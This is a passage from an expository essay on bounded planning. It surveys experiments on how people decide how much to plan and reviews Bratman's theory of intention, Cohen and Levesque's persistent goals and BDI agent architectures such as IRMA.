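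Callaway and colleagues treated clicking as a metalevel decision process and computed the best strategy for it. They compared people's clicks with this strategy, with the one-step shortcut, and with 48 heuristic strategies. Each heuristic strategy used one of three search orders: all the nearest stops first, one route to its end before any other, or whichever route looks best so far. It could add any of four rules for saving effort:

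- stop when a route is good enough
- stop when the best route is far enough ahead of the next
- abandon a route whose value falls too low
- look only a fixed number of steps ahead

Over four experiments, people's clicks broadly matched the best strategy, which described them better than any single heuristic did. People used familiar heuristics where these worked, and changed their approach when the structure of the web changed. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* (2018) had already reported both results from two earlier experiments. But people departed systematically from the best strategy, because they tended to consider stops in the order they would reach them.

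People could make much the same clicks without computing the best strategy, if they knew several heuristics and had a feel for when each works well. The optimal model is the simpler summary, because apart from an allowance for errors it has one adjustable parameter (the cost of a click), while the heuristic models have between three and nine. Clicking is also easier than planning in one's head, because a click gives an exact answer that stays on the screen, while a person planning mentally has to estimate the answer and remember it.

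### Learning how much to look

People may learn how much to plan by trial and error. In *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, He, Jain and Lieder (2022) recruited 208 people to plan 35 journeys each in a similar game. They varied the size of the rewards and deducted points for each click.

| Possible rewards | Price of a click | Average clicks per journey | Trend over the 35 journeys |
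|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 to 100 | 5 | 5.58 | Rising |
| −1,000 to 100 | 1 | 5.69 | Rising |
| −6 to 6 | 5 | 0.64 | Falling |
| −6 to 6 | 1 | 2.59 | Falling |

These changes are in the right direction. In the first two conditions, one stop in five has a hidden loss of 1,000 points, so it hardly matters whether a click deducts 1 point or 5, and the size of the deduction made no detectable difference. With the small rewards, the same calculation as before values a first click at 2 points, so it is worth making only when the deduction is 1. He and colleagues left out 15 people who never clicked, which is a slight problem because never clicking is a sensible strategy when rewards are small and the deduction is large.

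He and colleagues also compared two kinds of explanation for the learning: people might learn to estimate what each click is worth, or they might simply become more likely to repeat ways of clicking that have worked well, as in the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm REINFORCE. Models of the second kind better described 137 of the 193 people analysed. If this is right, people escape the regress much as the mail sorter did, except that learning does what the engineer did for the sorter. The evidence for any exact version of the mechanism is weaker, since the most successful of the eight models best described only about a quarter of people.

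Practice alone can also leave people far from the best strategy. Heindrich, Consul and Lieder (2024), in *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments*, recruited 330 people to plan flights through a network of 60 airports. Each inspection of an airport gave only a noisy reading of its value, so inspecting the same airport again could be worthwhile. Because the values varied most at the far end of the network, the strategy that Heindrich and colleagues computed chose a promising destination first and then worked backwards.

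After 12 practice rounds without help, people had a median score of 11.46, after subtracting the cost of inspections. The computed strategy scored 22.70 on the same problems. In 64% of the test rounds, they began by inspecting the nearest airports, where there was least to learn. A second group practised with a program that offered a few possible inspections, pointed out the best one and imposed a short wait after each mistake. Their median score was 22.67, about the same as the computed strategy's. With a sham tutor that gave random feedback, the median was 14.11, which was not significantly better than with no tutor.

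Limits of memory or attention cannot explain the unaided group's low scores, because similar people did twice as well after a short course. This counts against the idea that people already run the best program their brains can run, at least in an unfamiliar task. A defender could reply that starting with the nearest steps is sensible for most of the problems a person faces. The courier has to choose her first street now, and traffic may upset any plan she makes for her last street by the afternoon. This explains why people might bring the habit to the experiment, but not why 12 rounds of practice failed to correct it, when people in the spider game adapted fairly well.

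### Pruning, depth and hesitation

When people plan in their heads, researchers have to infer the search from other behaviour. In *Bonsai trees in your head*, Huys and colleagues (2012) asked people to plan short sequences of moves that won or lost points. People tended to prune, meaning that they stopped considering a sequence as soon as it contained a large loss. In the spider game, this would save effort and lose little, because an arm that begins with −10 can reach 10 at most, and other arms are usually better. But people in the study kept pruning even when large gains lay beyond the loss and pruning lost them many points. Large losses seem to trigger pruning as a reflex. A resource-rational planner would prune only when examining the rest of the branch was unlikely to be worth the effort.

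The depth of search is more flexible. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) fitted a search model to people's moves in a board game where players try to get four pieces in a row. They found that stronger players looked further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large collection of games played on phones. They inferred this depth from the model rather than observing it directly, but the model also predicted response times and eye movements. A theory that gives everyone the same fixed horizon therefore leaves out the effect of experience.

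A person can also save effort by planning distant steps vaguely. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, give the example of someone packing for a flight. She means to finish packing and then get a car to the airport, but she has not yet thought about how to get from security to the gate. In their model, a partial plan π̃ gives a probability to each action *a* in each situation *s* she might reach. Where she has not thought about a situation, the plan follows a default π̄ that makes every action equally likely. The cost of the plan is its distance from the default, added up over all situations:

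$$C(\tilde\pi,\bar\pi)=\sum_{s}\sum_a \tilde\pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)}{\bar\pi(a\mid s)}$$

At a junction with four exits, a firm decision on one exit requires 2 bits of information, while a 70% leaning towards one exit, with 10% for each of the others, requires only 0.64 bits. At each step the agent chooses how precisely to plan each part of the route, knowing that she can plan again later. The best partial plan is precise about places that affect her next move, such as the doorway out of the room, and vague about most of the rest.

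If people plan like this, they should hesitate longer before their first move when the best partial plan takes more effort to work out. Ho and colleagues tested this on 50 people, who each solved 50 mazes. Planning effort did predict hesitation, and it added more to the statistical model than any of seven alternative measures, including the length of the shortest path and how much searching a standard algorithm did. But on its own it explained only 12% of the variation in average hesitation between mazes.

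In a second experiment, with 60 people, the marker that the player was steering sometimes jumped to a random place in the maze. A player who had already planned for that place should need little time to respond. Response times rose with the difference between the model's partial plans for the old and new positions. But when Ho and colleagues added the straight-line distance of the jump to the analysis, distance was clearly the better predictor (15.8 against 4.8 on the test statistic they used). People may take longer to find a marker that has moved far across the screen. The first experiment is therefore better evidence for the theory.

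### Choosing what to notice

So far the planner has had a complete map and has had to decide how much of it to search. She could also leave things off the map. Savage thought that people do this when they isolate a small world, but he had no general rule for choosing one. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose such a rule. Let *c* be the set of details that the planner includes in her picture of the task, and let π_c be the best plan according to that picture. The value of the picture is

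$$VOR(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where *U*(π_c) is how well the plan works in the real task and |*c*| is the number of details. A simplified picture can therefore be false in many ways and still score well, as long as it leads to a good plan.

For example, suppose a maze has a left passage that takes 6 steps and a right passage that takes 10. Obstacle A blocks the left passage. Obstacle B is in the right passage, and going around it adds 2 steps. Obstacle C is away from both passages. Each step subtracts 1 from the score, as does each obstacle the person includes in their mental picture of the maze. If their plan runs into an obstacle they left out, they keep pushing against it, which counts as −100.

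| Obstacles in the picture | Plan | Result in the real maze | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left, 6 steps | Stuck at A, −100 | −100 |
| A | Right, 10 steps | Stuck at B, −100 | −101 |
| A and B | Right, 12 steps | Reaches the goal, −12 | −14 |
| A, B and C | Right, 12 steps | Reaches the goal, −12 | −15 |

None of the other four combinations scores better than −101, so the best picture contains A and B. The best route never goes near A, but a planner who overlooks A will choose the wrong passage. People would therefore overlook A if they notice only what is close to their path, but would notice A and ignore C if they choose details for their usefulness in planning.

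Ho and colleagues first tested this with 161 people and 12 mazes, each containing seven obstacles. After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings rose by about 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the model's probability of including an obstacle.

People may not be good judges of their own past awareness, so Ho and colleagues also tested memory. They designed new mazes in which some important obstacles lay far from the best route, and hid the obstacles once participants began to move. Afterwards, the 78 participants saw pairs of obstacles and chose the one that had been in the maze. They were more accurate and more confident about obstacles that the model included.

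These memories could have come from looking at the maze or moving through it, without any planning. To check this, Ho and colleagues showed the same patterns to 88 other people, for the same length of time, while they waited for a red dot to appear. Another 80 people followed a trail of crumbs along the original players' routes. The model still helped to predict what the original players remembered after the researchers accounted for both groups' memories. In another version of the experiment, people had to move the mouse over an obstacle to see it. They hovered over the useful obstacles more often and for longer.

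Awareness could also be a by-product of ordinary search, since a person who imagines walking along a path will notice whatever blocks it. Ho and colleagues compared their model with ten other predictors, including two search algorithms, distance from the route and closeness to bottlenecks, which some theories treat as natural sub-goals. On each of nine measures of attention or memory, removing their model from the combined analysis worsened the fit more than removing any other predictor, or all but one. Simpler influences on attention therefore matter too, but they do not account for the whole pattern.

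To find the best picture of a maze with seven obstacles under this rule, Ho and colleagues solved the maze for all 2⁷ = 128 combinations of obstacles, which is far more work than solving the full maze once. They do not claim that people do this, and they leave open how people find the right details. The experiments show that people tend to end up attending to useful details, but a theory of the process would also have to explain how someone can recognise a useful detail before solving the problem.

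### Planning a little, acting and planning again

A planner who saves effort will sometimes stop thinking just before the important step. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models how this leads to mistakes. The agent in the model draws a random limit on the number of situations it may examine. It searches until it finds the goal or reaches the limit, then adopts a plan that leads to the last situation it selected. It carries out this partial plan until the plan ends or something happens that the plan does not cover, then draws a new limit and plans again.

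The probability of a budget of *k* situations is

$$P(k)=\binom{k+r-1}{k}q^k(1-q)^r$$

The agent in effect tosses a biased coin to decide how long to plan. Each heads, which has probability *q*, lets it examine one more situation, and it stops at the *r*th tails. With *q* = 0.95 and *r* = 2, values that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used in simulations, the budget averages 38 situations but is 10 or fewer about 12% of the time. The agent is most likely to examine situations that seem close to the goal, but its estimate of closeness may leave out something important, such as a locked door.

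Suppose the agent has one key and wants a gem behind two locked doors. It could use the key on a third door, which has two more keys behind it. With a large enough search budget, the agent would discover that it needs those keys. With a small one, it finds only that opening the first door brings it closer to the gem, so it opens that door and gets stuck at the second. The agent followed its plan at every step, and that plan was the best it had found when its budget ran out.

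Many models of human error instead assume an agent that knows the value of every move but sometimes picks a worse one at random. Such an agent will often make a single bad move, but it is unlikely to make a long series of moves towards a dead end.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, compared the two accounts by asking people to guess an agent's goal from animations of its moves. They extended the random-budget model so that the agent could also misremember its goal or slip in carrying out a plan. In a game with keys and gems, the 18 people included in the analysis recognised which gem the agent wanted as soon as it opened the first door, even though it could no longer get that gem. The random-budget model gave the same answer, whereas the random-error model rated another gem, which was still within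 reach, as more likely. Across all the animations, the random-budget model's guesses correlated with people's at 0.87.

The simpler random-error model did better in a second game than in the first. In this game, an agent spelled words by stacking lettered blocks. The random-budget model again matched the 27 people's guesses best overall, with a correlation of 0.86, but the random-error model did about as well on mistaken plans. Alanqary and colleagues suggest this was because the agent could undo these mistakes in a move or two, so they looked like slips in execution. Mistakes that take more moves to undo are needed to tell bad planning from bad execution.

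Both games test how people interpret other people's mistakes, and people could be wrong about how others plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the random-budget model on planners themselves, by recording five people playing the two games and using the model to infer their goals. Three quarters of the way through, the model's best guess was correct 79% of the time in the key game, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in the block game, which had five. The model is close enough to human planning to be useful for inferring goals, but five people are too few to establish that human budgets vary as the model assumes.

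A random budget also doesn't depend on what is at stake, whereas the people in He and colleagues' experiment learned to look further ahead when doing so was worthwhile. The randomness probably stands in for factors the model leaves out, such as the size of the reward or how tired the planner is. The model's rule for replanning is just as simple. The agent keeps its partial plan until the plan runs out or fails to cover what has happened, even if a better option has appeared.

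## Intentions and partial plans in Bratman's theory

The simulated planner of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues keeps to its partial plan because its programmers gave it that rule. People also tend to keep to their plans, and Michael Bratman has argued that this is usually sensible for agents with limited time and attention. In the theory he set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), an intention is part of a partial plan, and it shapes a person's later thinking as well as her actions.

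Roy (2008) points out in *Thinking before Acting* that decision theory works with an agent's preferences and information, and that an intention is at most the result of weighing her options. Bratman treats intentions as inputs to deliberation as well, because what a person has already decided affects what she considers next.

Bratman begins with intentions about the future and asks what purpose they serve for the people who have them. Many philosophers before him had begun with intentional actions, such as raising an arm to signal a cab, and explained them by a desire (to signal) and a belief (that raising an arm will do it). Starting there makes it easy to assume that an intention to do something next week is also a mixture of desire and belief.

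### The flight home

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman uses the example of a weekend away from home. He intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. This settles when he will return, so he can stop comparing Sunday with Monday, and his spouse can plan to meet him when he lands. The intention also means he has to decide how to get from the hotel to the airport.

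One option is the afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, and that plan rules it out before he has compared its price or comfort with anything else. He could still take a cab or a bus after seeing his friend, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. If he settles on a cab at six, then at six he will normally go and find one without further thought.

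So he still weighs his options as decision theory recommends, but his plan determines which options he weighs. This can save a lot of work. With four flights, six ways to spend the afternoon and five ways to reach the airport, there are 120 combinations, but someone who settles the three questions one at a time considers at most 15 options. However, he may never consider the best combination. Perhaps the limousine was so good that he should have met his friend in the morning.

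The plan is partial, since he can decide to fly on Sunday long before he decides when to leave the hotel. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani distinguishes two ways plans are partial, using the example of someone feeding a family of four for a weekend. The shopper's plan leaves out details, such as how many grams of cheese to buy, and leaves some of the timing open. The shopper has to buy the food before cooking it, but can put the pasta and the oil in the cart in either order.

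Plans are also hierarchical, with intentions about means below intentions about ends. If Bratman can't find a cab on Sunday, he can reconsider whether to take a cab or a bus without reconsidering his flight or affecting his spouse's arrangements.

The filter on options is looser in practice than the limousine example suggests. Cariani notes that people often plan for situations that may not arise, such as a bike route in case the weekend is dry and a museum trip in case it rains. People also reconsider some options that conflict with their plans, and a computer architecture that Bratman and two colleagues later based on the theory allows this too.

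### Three norms

A person can have plenty of intentions and still plan badly. Bratman's theory therefore includes norms that intentions should meet.

The first requirement on intentions is consistency. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) distinguishes a weak and a strong form. A person's intentions are weakly consistent if they fit together into one plan that does not contradict itself. They are strongly consistent if she could also carry out the whole plan in the world as she believes it to be. For example, her intentions to have dinner at six and catch a flight at seven are weakly consistent, but they are not strongly consistent if she believes that the airport is an hour and a half from the restaurant. Bratman requires strong consistency, other things being equal.

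The second norm, means-end coherence, requires a person to fill in her plan in time, but not immediately. On Thursday, Bratman need not know how he will get to the airport. By late Sunday afternoon he must have decided, because he believes he can't catch the plane otherwise. At any point, his sub-plans must be as detailed as he thinks they need to be by then.

The third norm is stability, which means that a person should normally not reconsider a settled question, though any intention can be revoked. Donald Davidson, another philosopher of action, had compared an intention about the future to "an interim report" on what seems desirable given present beliefs, with no general reason to act on it if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Bratman thinks Davidson overlooks the pressure towards stability. If Bratman reconsidered flying on Sunday every time he learned something new, his plan would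 save him no thought and be of little use to his spouse.

### From limited resources to plans

Why should anyone plan ahead, instead of crossing each bridge when she comes to it? Bratman gives two main reasons, which are the cost of deliberation and the need for coordination. Spelled out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Deliberation takes time and other resources, so an agent can do only so much of it at the moment of action.
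2. An agent with complex goals has to coordinate her actions with one another and with the actions of other people.
3. She can meet both needs by settling some questions in advance, provided that her decisions normally control what she does and that she does not constantly reopen them.
4. She cannot foresee everything, and working out every detail early would use up the time she hoped to save, so she should leave much of the plan open.
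5. A partial plan is useful only if she can carry out the whole of it, and only if she fills in each part before she needs it.

Bratman concludes that agents with these limits and needs generally do better if they make partial plans and keep them consistent, coherent and stable.

The first premise is a reason to think early. A courier approaching a junction has a few seconds to choose a lane, but she can use what she worked out at breakfast. On this premise alone, she could treat the breakfast decision as advice to follow or ignore at the junction. The second premise is a reason to treat a decision as a commitment. Bratman's spouse needs to know that he will be on Sunday's plane, and hearing that Sunday looked like the best day when he thought about it on Thursday is little help.

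The third premise describes intention in terms of these needs, as a state that settles a question, controls action and resists reconsideration. Without the fourth, the argument would support Savage's single choice of a strategy for one's whole life, which nobody can make. The fifth adds the norms of consistency and means-end coherence, while the norm of stability is already part of the third.

The argument does not depend on what the agent wants. Bratman calls the ability to settle on coordinating plans "a kind of universal means", because it helps people to pursue very different goals. The argument therefore applies widely, but it shows only that being a planner is useful in general. Someone could accept this and still ask why she should follow one of the norms when it does her no good. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, grants that the practical benefits do not fully explain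 the force of the norms in the particular case. Whether an intention is itself a reason to act is also disputed.

### Desire and prediction

Desire is the easiest state of mind to distinguish from intention. The textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* quotes a 1990 passage in which Bratman calls his desire to play basketball this afternoon "merely a potential influencer of my conduct". He still has to weigh it against his other desires. Once he intends to play, he normally stops weighing the pros and cons, and when the afternoon comes he plays.

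Desires and intentions are also subject to different norms. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball and finish a paper today while knowing that he can't do both, but it would be a mistake to intend both. An intention can also settle a matter that desire leaves open. Two flights may be equally attractive to him, but he has to choose one before anyone can meet him at the airport.

Prediction is harder to separate from intention, because people usually expect to do what they intend. The philosophers Paul Grice and Gilbert Harman held that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. One piece of evidence is that it sounds odd to say "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go."

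Bratman replies with the example of an absent-minded cyclist who intends to stop at the bookstore on his way home, but knows that once he is on his bike he tends to go into "automatic pilot" and forget. If he thought about it, he would believe neither that he was going to stop nor that he was going to ride past, yet he still plans to stop. Bratman's consistency norm allows this, because it requires only that the cyclist's beliefs not rule out his stopping. Someone who shares Grice's view could answer that the cyclist merely hopes to stop, or intends only to try. Bratman claims only that such examples make the belief requirement doubtful, and his argument for plans does not depend on rejecting it.

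### Aiming at two targets

Bratman argues against what he calls the Simple View, the intuitive idea that a person who does something intentionally must have intended to do it. His argument uses an example involving two video games.

A player guides a missile towards a target in each of two games. The games are difficult, but he is skilled and can play one with each hand. He earns a reward for hitting either target. The machines are linked, and he knows that they will both shut down if he is about to hit both targets at once. He can therefore hit either target but not both.

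He decides to play both games anyway. To see why this is sensible, suppose that he would be on course to hit the target 30% of the time in each game, independently, and that the machines shut down whenever he is on course to hit both. If he plays one game, his chance of a reward is 0.3. If he plays both, the machines shut down only 9% of the time, and his chance of hitting exactly one target is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

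Suppose he hits target 1 in the way he was trying to. He seems to have hit it intentionally, so according to the Simple View he must have intended to hit it. He was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so he must have intended to hit that too. But he knew that he could not hit both, so the two intentions would violate the consistency norm and he would have been irrational. Since playing both games was reasonable, Bratman concludes that he did not intend to hit either target. He may have intended to try to hit each of them, or to hit one of the two.

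A defender of the Simple View might say that the player intentionally hit one of the two targets, which is all he intended, but did not intentionally hit target 1 in particular. Bratman agrees that this would be right for someone who fires a single shot at two targets close together. But the player with two machines guides one missile by watching target 1, and stops because he sees that he has hit that target.

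Another reply is that the consistency norm has exceptions, and that the player is entitled to two inconsistent intentions because they improve his chances. Bratman answers that trying to hit each target gives him the same chances, so he need not intend to hit both. This assumes that trying to hit something differs from intending to hit it, which a defender of the Simple View may deny. Bratman finds the difference in the rest of the player's plans. If the player intended to hit target 1, he would have to rule out anything he believed incompatible with hitting it, including hitting target 2. But he tries to hit target 1 without ruling out hitting target 2.

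### Two bombers

An agent can also foresee a result of her action without intending it. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces the passage in which Bratman compares two bombers, a case he developed from examples by Elizabeth Anscombe and Jonathan Bennett. Both bombers want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to kill the children and terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that the bombing will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried about this a great deal, but has decided that destroying the plant outweighs it.

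Both men expect to kill the children, but only Terror Bomber seems to intend to. The roles of intention explain the difference. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, so he needs to find out when they will be at school. He must also reject options that would save them, such as giving a warning. If the children survive, his plan has failed and he may try again. Strategic Bomber doesn't have to work out how to kill them. If he learns that the school will be closed on Friday, he can gladly postpone the raid until then, as long as the plant will still be there.

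In Bratman's milder example of the same distinction, he intends to run a marathon and believes that this will wear down his sneakers. He will think about how to get to the track by nine, but not about how to wear down his sneakers. Yet if the sneakers are a family heirloom and he notices the damage as he runs, he may be wearing them down intentionally. This gives him a second reason to reject the Simple View, because people seem to call some actions intentional without counting them as part of the agent's plan.

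The bombers are better known from moral philosophy, where they appear in debates about the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine says that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm you foresee, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to your end. Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, objects that the case does not say enough about what the bombers believe. If they have the same beliefs about what each raid would achieve, it is unclear why Terror Bomber sets out to kill the children at all. That unwarranted choice, rather than double effect, may be what makes him worse. The objection leaves Bratman's use of the case largely intact, because his main interest was in the psychology and Di Nucci's question already assumes that Terror Bomber set out to kill the children.

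### Could an intention be made of beliefs and desires?

An intention can differ from any single desire or belief and still consist of several together. Cariani attributes this objection to the philosophers David Velleman and Michael Ridge, who hold that intentions consist of beliefs and desires. If they are right, Bratman has described an important pattern in people's thinking but not a new kind of mental state.

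An account that reduces intentions to beliefs and desires has to say which beliefs and desires they are. Grice had proposed a related analysis, in which intending to do something consists of willing it and believing that one will do it as a result. Willing here is an attitude in favour of the action, and it is also present whenever someone acts intentionally. An advantage of this analysis is that it explains the consistency norm, since every intention contains a belief and beliefs ought to be consistent.

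But the absent-minded cyclist has no such belief. One could weaken the requirement, so that he need only believe he is more likely than not to stop. But Bratman points out that intentions might then not fit into a single plan, as rational intentions should be able to. Suppose someone thinks she has a 60% chance of finishing a report today and, independently, a 60% chance of repairing her bike. She could intend each, but her chance of doing both is 36%, so she could not intend to do both.

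A reductionist could instead drop the belief and say that an intention is an act of will that the person is disposed to keep consistent with her other plans. Bratman objects that this makes the consistency norm arbitrary. The video-game player does nothing wrong in willing each of two incompatible results, so the reductionist has to explain why some acts of will should be consistent when others need not be.

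These arguments count against particular reductions of intention, and a reductionist can always look for a better one. She might add a desire not to reopen the question, which would account for stability. But if a strong temptation can outweigh that desire like any other, the agent hasn't settled what to do. If it can't, the desire plays the role that Bratman gives to intention, and the dispute is mainly about what to call it.

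The philosopher Richard Holton has also criticised the reductionists. According to Cariani, Holton discusses both arguments that states with the broad features of intentions would be useful and psychological evidence that people have them. The psychological evidence is relevant if someone doubts that people ever settle questions in advance. It is less decisive against Velleman and Ridge, who could accept that people have such states but say they consist of beliefs and desires.

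Cariani thinks the question hardly matters to someone designing an artificial agent. The designer needs one component to store what the agent wants and another to store what it has decided, because the two do different jobs. The question arguably matters just as little to Bratman's argument from limited resources, which concerns what intentions do and would still hold if they turned out to consist of something else.

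### Intention as a persistent goal

The computer scientists Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), defined intention in a formal logic whose basic attitudes are beliefs and goals. They took their requirements for intention from Bratman. A 1994 summary titled *Cohen and Levesque* lists seven of these requirements, including that intentions pose problems for the agent to solve, that they filter out conflicting intentions, that agents tend to try again after a failure, and that agents need not intend all the side effects they expect.

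The central idea is the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if she has the goal that *p* will become true, believes that it is not true yet, and will not drop the goal until she believes either that *p* is true or that it never will be. In symbols,

$$\text{PGoal}(p) = \text{Goal}(\Diamond p)\,\wedge\,\text{Bel}(\neg p)\,\wedge\,\text{Before}\big(\text{Bel}(p)\vee\text{Bel}(\Box\neg p),\ \neg\text{Goal}(\Diamond p)\big)$$

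where ◇*p* means that *p* will be true at some time, □¬*p* means that it never will be, and Before(*x*, *y*) means that *x* has to happen before *y* can. An agent intends to do an action if she has a persistent goal of reaching a state in which she believed she was about to do it and then did it. The clause about belief excludes doing the action by accident.

The definition captures how people persist. If the courier rings the bell and nobody answers, she still believes that the parcel is undelivered and that she could deliver it, so she keeps the goal and tries again.

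The logic also partly separates intentions from side effects. An agent's goals are whatever is true in all the futures she has chosen, and she can choose only futures she believes possible. Strategic Bomber believes that the children will die if he destroys the plant, so their deaths are among his goals. But the goal need not persist. If he learns that the school is empty, he can give up the goal without believing that the children are dead or that they never will be. This gives the right answer when his belief changes. But if he keeps believing that the children will die until he has destroyed the plant, their deaths meet every condition for a persistent goal. Whether he has that persistent goal at take-off therefore depends on what he learns during the flight, whereas for Bratman it depends on how he is disposed to plan.

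The definition requires *p* to become true eventually, but doesn't specify when. Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, make this their main criticism of the tradition that Cohen and Levesque began. They illustrate it with Bobby, a household robot. The first version of Bobby sets out to buy beer, turns back when someone tells it to clean the house, and abandons the cleaning when someone else wants snow removed from a car. The manufacturer's second version doesn't give up tasks so easily, but it puts off the shopping until the last moment, is held up by an open bridge and reaches the store after closing time. The third version can schedule its tasks. It agrees to shop at two but then accepts a three-hour cleaning job at noon, so the tasks overlap and dinner doesn't get made.

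For van Zee and colleagues, an intention is an action paired with a time. The robot keeps a database of its beliefs and intentions, which are coherent only if it believes it can perform all its intended actions at their scheduled times. Intentions to shop at two o'clock and to clean from noon to three would fail this test.

The test still allows some strange plans. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food now and cleaning equipment later, but has enough money for only one of them. The two intentions count as coherent if Bobby could rob a bank in between. If there is no other way to pay for both, the database implies that Bobby will rob the bank. Van Zee and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their condition requires only that the robot not believe its plan impossible. Bratman's means-end coherence is stronger because it would require Bobby to settle on an acceptable way of getting the money by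 the time it was needed.

Another complaint is that Cohen and Levesque's agents are too stubborn. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) describe an agent as "fanatically" committed if she keeps a goal until she believes it is achieved or unachievable. Cohen and Levesque also defined a relativised commitment, which the agent can give up when she no longer believes some further condition. The courier can then stop trying to deliver a parcel if she learns that the customer has cancelled the order.

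Singh argues in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* that a theory of commitment has to connect it with the rationality of limited agents, and that Cohen and Levesque's theory fails to do so. For Bratman, people keep to their plans because thinking takes time and effort. Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal doesn't take either into account. If a flood turns the courier's last delivery into a nine-hour drive, the delivery is still possible and the customer still wants the parcel, so under this definition she has to keep driving. She could make her goal conditional on the drive being worthwhile, but then she would have to keep checking whether it was, which is work her plan was supposed to spare her.

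## When to reconsider a plan

The courier needs a rule for when to reconsider her plans. It should keep her from driving on through a flood without making her ask at every junction whether the trip is still worthwhile. It also has to be quick to apply, because she hears far more news in a day than she has time to consider.

Cariani separates reconsideration, which reopens a settled question, from revision, which changes the plan as a result. Suppose someone has booked a train and a hotel to see a Broadway musical, then learns that a favourite artist is playing near her home that weekend. If she thinks it over and goes to New York anyway, she has reconsidered without revising. If she chooses the concert, she revises her plan and also has to cancel the hotel and sell her theatre ticket. Rules for reconsideration cover only which news should make her think again.

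### Three kinds of commitment

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, illustrate the difficulty with the example of an air traffic system that works out a landing order and tells pilots to speed up, slow down or hold. The wind may change while the system is calculating or while the aircraft are flying to meet their landing times. Decision theory would have the system recalculate after every change, but the wind could change again during each recalculation. An ordinary computer program would carry out the original landing order to the end without checking whether it still made sense.

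Rao and Georgeff's solution is to store the chosen course of action as an intention, separate from the system's beliefs and desires, and to add a rule for dropping it. They describe three such rules. A blindly committed agent refuses any change in her beliefs or desires that conflicts with her commitment. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and drops the commitment if they require it. An open-minded agent also drops it if her desires change in a way that requires this. For a courier on her way to deliver a parcel, the rules work out as follows:

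| What happens | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood makes the address unreachable | Keeps going | Gives up | Gives up |
| She no longer wants to make the delivery | Keeps going | Keeps going | Gives up |
| A better-paid delivery comes up nearby | Keeps going | Keeps going | Keeps going |

In the last case she can still make the original delivery and still wants to, so none of the rules allows her to drop it. But she might do well to compare the two jobs. Rao and Georgeff argue that an agent can limit how often she makes such comparisons if she can instantly recognise a potentially significant change, but the hard part is building a mechanism that can do this.

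### An architecture with a filter

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned Bratman's theory of intention into an outline design for an artificial agent. By 1990 Pollack was calling the design IRMA, for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. It has four stores of information: beliefs, desires, adopted plans, and a plan library of recipes, which are beliefs about what actions would achieve what results. An agent can have a recipe for baking bread without having adopted a plan to bake.

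Suppose the agent has decided to read a certain book today. A component called the means-end reasoner proposes ways to get it, such as going to the bookstore or the library. It can do this at any time, but must do so once the plan is in danger of failing for lack of detail. Another component, the opportunity analyser, proposes options in response to changes in the world, whether or not they serve the agent's existing intentions. It might propose borrowing the book from a friend who has a copy, or going indoors because a storm is coming.

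Each option then goes through a compatibility filter, which checks whether it fits the agent's existing plans. If it does, the agent weighs it against any other surviving options in the deliberation stage. Deliberation produces new intentions, which become part of her plans and help to filter later options.

The more of her plan an agent has settled, the more options the filter excludes. If she has decided to pay for the book in cash, the filter will reject spending all her cash on lunch. If she has decided only to buy the book, the filter will allow the expensive lunch, because she could pay for the book by card.

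The filter saves effort only if checking an option is much easier than weighing it. Bratman and colleagues suggest a filter that looks only at times and places, and rejects any option that overlaps in the wrong way with something the agent already intends to do. For an important class of cases, a known algorithm can run this check in polynomial time. They also consider rougher filters, which may be "leaky" and let through some incompatible options, or "clogged" and block some compatible ones.

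With only this filter, the agent would never weigh the better-paid delivery. The architecture therefore runs a filter override alongside it, with a set of conditions for taking an incompatible option seriously. If a rejected option meets one of them, the agent weighs it against the intention it conflicts with, though she may still keep that intention.

An agent drops a plan without needing the override when she believes she can no longer carry it out. If the plan was a means to a further end, her larger plan now has a gap, which the means-end reasoner tries to fill. Otherwise, the desire behind the abandoned plan may lead to a new one when an opportunity arises.

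### Why the override has to make mistakes

Suppose the courier hears 100 traffic reports in a day, each a possible reason to change her route. She needs a minute to think each one through, and acting on five of them would save her ten minutes each. If she considers them all, she spends 100 minutes to save 50, so she would do better to ignore the reports.

Now suppose she can first run a three-second check on each item, such as whether the news mentions a road she is about to use. The checks take five minutes altogether. They pick out 14 items, including four of the five useful ones, and she spends 14 minutes thinking those through. She spends 19 minutes in total and saves 40, a net gain of 21. But if each check took half a minute, she would spend 64 minutes to save 40. The override therefore has to take much less effort than deliberation.

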